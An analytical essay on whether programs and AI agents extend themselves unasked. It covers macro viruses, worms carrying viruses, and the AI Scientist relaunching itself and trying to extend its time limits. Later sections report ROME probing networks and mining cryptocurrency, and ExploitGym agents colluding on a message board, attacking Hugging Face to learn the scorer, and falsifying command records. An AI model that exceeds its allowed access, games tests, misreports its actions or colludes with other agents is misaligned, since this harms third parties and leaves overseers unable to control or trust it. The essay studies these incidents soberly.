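In *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski compares how the internet routes data with how the brain's cortex passes information through hubs, and wonders how we would know if the internet were already aware of itself. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* treats whether a strong AI could emerge from the internet as an open question. Similar wiring is weak evidence either way, because the same computer can run very different programs, such as a route planner or a chess program. Awareness is also separate from the ability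 to write and run new code.

In *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as a complete explanation, because it describes no mechanism and leads to no new predictions. He accepts that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, because a detailed theory describes how. By this standard, the claim that the internet will wake up because it is large explains very little, though the essay doesn't prove that the internet can't wake up.

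Yudkowsky (2002) had answered the idea more directly in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI:This is how we do it*. He argued that waking a network by accident would take enormously more computing power than doing it deliberately, so someone would build an AI on purpose long before the internet produced one. He compared the accident to mice arising from straw and dirty shirts. He wrote that this would happen with a planet-sized heap and 850 million years, but that genetic engineering would be a lot faster.

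Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, as already granted in the comparison with mice. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, our own existence doesn't show how often evolution succeeds. Evolution also involved more than size and time. Organisms copied themselves, the copies varied, and some variants left more descendants than others. Dyson's proposal includes copying, variation and selection, so it is more plausible than the idea that size is enough, but it can work only if software on real computers undergoes all three.

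### How ordinary software prevents evolution

Suppose a delivery firm runs the route planner on 500 computers, and a fault changes one instruction on one of them in a way that happens to shorten the routes. In a living population, such a mutation could spread because the organism passes it to its offspring, but the planner doesn't copy itself. The other 499 computers got their copies from the planner's maker, and the maker's next update will overwrite the change.

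The change would also have to survive several safeguards that engineers introduced for reliability and security:

- A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a file. An installer can recalculate it and reject the file if the number doesn't match. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion.
- Memory protection stops a faulty program from writing into another program's memory, and usually from overwriting its own instructions.
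- With signed code, the publisher attaches a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check. Changing even one instruction makes the check fail. Some systems then refuse to run the program, while others only warn the user.
- Version control keeps a history of every change that programmers commit to the source code. If an accidental change gets in, they can find it and restore an earlier version.

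Programmers produce variation when they write new versions, and users select among them, so people direct both steps. *The Selfish Machine* argues that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People can select for traits they want, such as obedience, whereas selection in the wild favours whatever survives. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary software would evolve a drive to preserve itself, although people may also select for traits without realising it.

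These safeguards are much better at stopping random changes than deliberate edits. If an agent has permission to edit source files, memory protection doesn't stop it, and version control will record its edits like anyone else's. A signed program may also run an unsigned script. The firm would therefore need other controls for an agent built on a language model, such as denying it write access to its own scaffold.

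### Malware that changed by accident

Malware, software written to cause harm or spread without permission, is the best test of Dyson's idea outside the laboratory. It copies itself from computer to computer, and anti-virus programs remove the versions they recognise.

In the 1990s, many viruses spread as macros, small programs inside Word documents. *Macro Virus Identification Problems* (Bontchev) explains that a macro virus often consisted of several independent macros, and that two viruses could share some of them. Word's macro language copied macros by name, so if two viruses on one computer had macros with the same name, one virus could pick up a macro from the other. *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999) calls this mating and reports that the resulting viruses still replicated. Some also carried ScanProt, a macro that Microsoft had released to protect users against an earlier virus.

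Macro viruses also changed through damage. *Mushy Mutating Macros* attributes nearly all of the more than 70 variants of one virus, NPAD, to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so an error there did not stop it from spreading. Another virus, Johnny, included a macro that contained only a comment from its writer. If a suspicious user deleted that macro, the rest of the virus still worked and became a new variant. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) calls degraded variants "devolved", however, and some of these could no longer replicate.

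The closest case to the one in question is a virus called Wazzu. Office 97 translated old macros into a new programming language when a user opened and saved a document. Microsoft had planned to block viruses from this process, but the block didn't work in a test version, according to *The Macro Virus infestation*. Somebody probably opened an infected document in that version, and the software automatically turned Wazzu into a Word 97 virus, which then spread around the world. A new component had changed Wazzu's code without anyone intending it. But Microsoft's programmers had supplied the translator, and Wazzu did not choose or evaluate the change.

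Translation also created a dilemma for anti-virus companies. To recognise the new versions, they could convert every virus in their collections themselves. *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, also by Bontchev, notes that this would mean creating new viruses, which their professional ethics forbade.

Macro viruses were copied, varied and selected, but the accidental changes swapped, damaged, removed or translated parts that people had already written. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), by Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször, explores how malware might evolve new functions by itself. It cites Spafford's extensive review from the early years of computer viruses, which found no functional evolution in them. It also says that most standard programming languages don't withstand random changes well.

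*Taking the redpill* (2011) describes the problem as a shortage of harmless mutations in x86, the instruction set of most personal computers. Without enough of them, a program can't change much and still work, so evolving a new function would need a language that tolerates mutations better. Schulte and colleagues later found considerable tolerance of mutations in ordinary software, so this obstacle may be smaller than it seemed. *Taking the redpill* argues that malware could evolve new ways to spread, and that this is less unlikely than it first appears, because experiments with artificial and natural evolution have shown that complex features can evolve in an acceptable time. This possibility is theoretical, and the paper reports no observed case.

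### Viruses inside worms

The best-known accidental combination involved two kinds of malware, a virus, which attaches its code to other programs, and a worm, which is a complete program that spreads by itself. Botezatu (2012) explains in *Virus infects worm by mistake* that a virus may infect a worm on the same computer because the worm is an executable file like any other. The worm then spreads the virus along with itself.

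In one case, the virus Virtob infected the worm Rimecud. Virtob adds its code to a program so that the added code runs first, followed by the original program. Rimecud could spread through file-sharing services, USB drives and instant messages. The infected file contained both programs' functions, including two separate ways for outsiders to control the computer. Some viruses can't travel between computers by themselves, so an accident like this can give them an ability that their writers left out.

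The security company Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations among 10 million infected files, or 0.4%. Its *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) extrapolates that percentage to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide, which gives 260,000 combinations. The 0.4% isn't the probability that a worm and a virus will merge, because a single accidental merger can leave thousands of copies as the worm reproduces the virus each time it spreads.

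Botezatu writes that the combined programs do more damage than either programmer intended. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) replies that the company gave no evidence that a combined pair is more destructive than the two programs running separately, but accepts that the virus might spread more easily.

Very little new code had to arise by chance for these mergers to happen. The virus could already attach itself to executable files and the worm could already spread, so little more was needed than for both to be on the same computer. Botezatu also describes a hypothetical case in which anti-virus software removes the virus but leaves the worm slightly altered, so that scanners no longer recognise it. That change would also be unintended and would again come from another program.

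### The AI Scientist

Language-model agents can write new code instead of recombining old parts. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, uses language models to propose experiments, program and run them, and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Lu and colleagues, reports several things the system did that nobody had requested.

In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar code libraries. The system had very little sandboxing (restrictions that confine a program to a closed environment).

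The system was writing and editing experiment code, which was its job, rather than rewriting itself. In the relaunch case, it changed the experiment file so that the code started the same system again, without improving it. Extending the time limit is closer to goal-directed self-programming, because it plausibly served the goal of finishing the experiment, but a longer limit would only have given the same experiment more time.

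An independent test gives little sign that the system was becoming more general. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that the system depended heavily on the user's experiment template and made only small changes to it. In one case, the first round of editing added 392 characters to a file of 6,260, the second added four, and the other three added nothing. Five of twelve ideas failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. Another experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting, but the system used the same value each time and didn't detect the mistake. A system that can't reliably judge its own results lacks the evaluator it needs to improve itself.

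The AI Scientist later became more general, but its designers made the change. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a version that no longer needs a human-written template for each area of research. The code this version generates can only read and write files in a separate folder for each run.

### ROME's unrequested actions

ROME is a language model trained to use tools and complete programming tasks. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected an outside attack or a configuration error, but the violations recurred across runs and coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running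 code.

The model tried to reach other parts of the internal network. It opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get past the firewall, and it used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training a model to use tools, which suggests that the actions helped the model towards some goal. This could be true of the attempts to reach the network, since more access can be useful for many tasks. It is harder to see how mining cryptocurrency would have earned a reward for programming, and the developers don't explain this. A model that tries many actions during training might also take some harmful ones that don't help it towards any goal.

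ROME did not rewrite its own code in any of these incidents. The developers' training program was changing ROME's weights throughout. If an unrequested action had earned a reward, that program could have made ROME more likely to repeat it. The developers responded to the incidents by producing new training examples in which agents complete tasks without unsafe actions.

### The July 2026 message board

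The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents working together.

Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents. One agent then set up a message board to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

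METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the proof of success that the scorer required, but they put much of the effort into the attack because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained that proof. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included such a check. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

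The board gave the group retention, which no single agent had. An agent normally started without knowing what earlier agents had tried, but one that found the board could build on their results. Agents also divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to provide information for the others. METR says that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

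The agents accumulated knowledge about how to cheat the test, but METR doesn't describe them rewriting their scaffolds or weights. The closest they came was tampering with their own records, by developing ways to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The group also had a weak evaluator. Agents could test techniques on their own computers, but they didn't know what the scorer would accept. Some set traps to reveal information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. A reliable score might have let the group build on its findings much faster.

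### Which cases meet the claim

People describe very different events as a program "extending itself", and three of them are easy to confuse:

- *Getting round a limit* lets a program do something that a rule or restriction would have prevented. The AI Scientist tried this with its time limit, and ROME did it with its network connection.
- *Adding a tool* gives a program something new to use. The AI Scientist's unfamiliar libraries are a minor example, since importing libraries is a normal part of programming. The message board and the methods for falsifying records are stronger ones, because agents built them unasked.
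- *Rewriting oneself* changes the procedure by which a program chooses or carries out its actions, and the change remains the next time the program runs.

One way to tell them apart is to start a fresh copy of the program on the same task, without any tools or notes from earlier runs. If it behaves as the original did at the start, the program hasn't rewritten itself. By this test, a new ExploitGym agent that never found the board would be no different from the first one.

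The table compares the cases with the three claims in the question.

| Case | Changed its own code? | Served its goal? | Became more general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro viruses | yes, by accident or through other software | no goal | no |
| Worms carrying viruses | no, the virus changed the worm | no goal | no, but it combined two sets of functions |
| AI Scientist relaunching itself | only the experiment code it was meant to write | unclear | no |
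| AI Scientist extending its time limit | tried to change the limit in code | probably | no |
| ROME during training | no, the training program changed its weights | unclear for the mining | no sign of it |
| ExploitGym agents | no rewriting reported, but they falsified records | yes, they wanted to pass the test | no, though they achieved more together |

No case meets all three claims. In the malware cases, the code changed but had no goal. The ExploitGym agents had a goal and pursued it in ways nobody had planned, but the reported extensions were outside their own code. Their broad abilities also came from the models' training, which ended before any agent found the board.

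None of this shows that the agents had taken up a new goal "for themselves" either, since passing the test was the goal they had been given. ROME's mining looks more like a separate goal, but one resource-intensive action is weak evidence of a lasting goal, especially when nobody has established its cause.

### Why these cases don't give a probability

Estimating how often agents extend themselves unasked requires knowing how many could have done so and how many did. There is no public count of agents that can write to their own source files, so a hundred known incidents could mean a high rate among a few thousand agents or a tiny rate among billions of runs.

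Even the message board doesn't provide a useful rate. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 100,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were about 1% to 6% of them. But many of the agents had impossible tasks, and those that joined could recruit or help others, so the 1,200 didn't join independently. The test also involved breaking into software, which is an unusual job. The owner of a route-planning agent could learn almost nothing from the percentage about the chance that the agent would rewrite its search routine.

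A careful count of agents that edit their own code unasked could set an upper limit on the rate even if it found none. If someone monitored 10,000 comparable, independently acting agents with access to their own code and saw no such edits, the true rate would probably be below 0.03%, because a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. There is no such count for the incidents above. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to have enough access to determine, among other things, how often similar incidents occurred during training.

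Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 surprising incidents from AI research in *AI Finds A Way* and checked their accuracy. Sixteen were first-hand accounts not previously published in this form. Dharna and colleagues say that such stories usually circulate informally, so many others have probably gone unrecorded. But dramatic incidents also attract more attention than the many runs in which nothing unusual happens.

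Some reports also make an AI's actions look more spontaneous than they were by leaving out the prompts. In a safety test before GPT-4's release, the model got a person to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. News reports presented this as the model spontaneously hiring a human, but Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers had suggested hiring someone, provided the account and operated the website for the model. The model itself chose to tell the worker that it had a vision impairment.

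METR's investigation was detailed but could have missed things. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR says that these agents were often unreliable and that its data left out a small part of the activity.

Incidents that cause trouble are also easier to find. ROME's developers learned of its actions from a firewall alert, not from their training results, and the AI Scientist's relaunching became obvious when the processes multiplied. A route-planning agent that replaced its search routine with a better one might not set off any alarm, and its owner would see shorter routes and might have no reason to look at the code.
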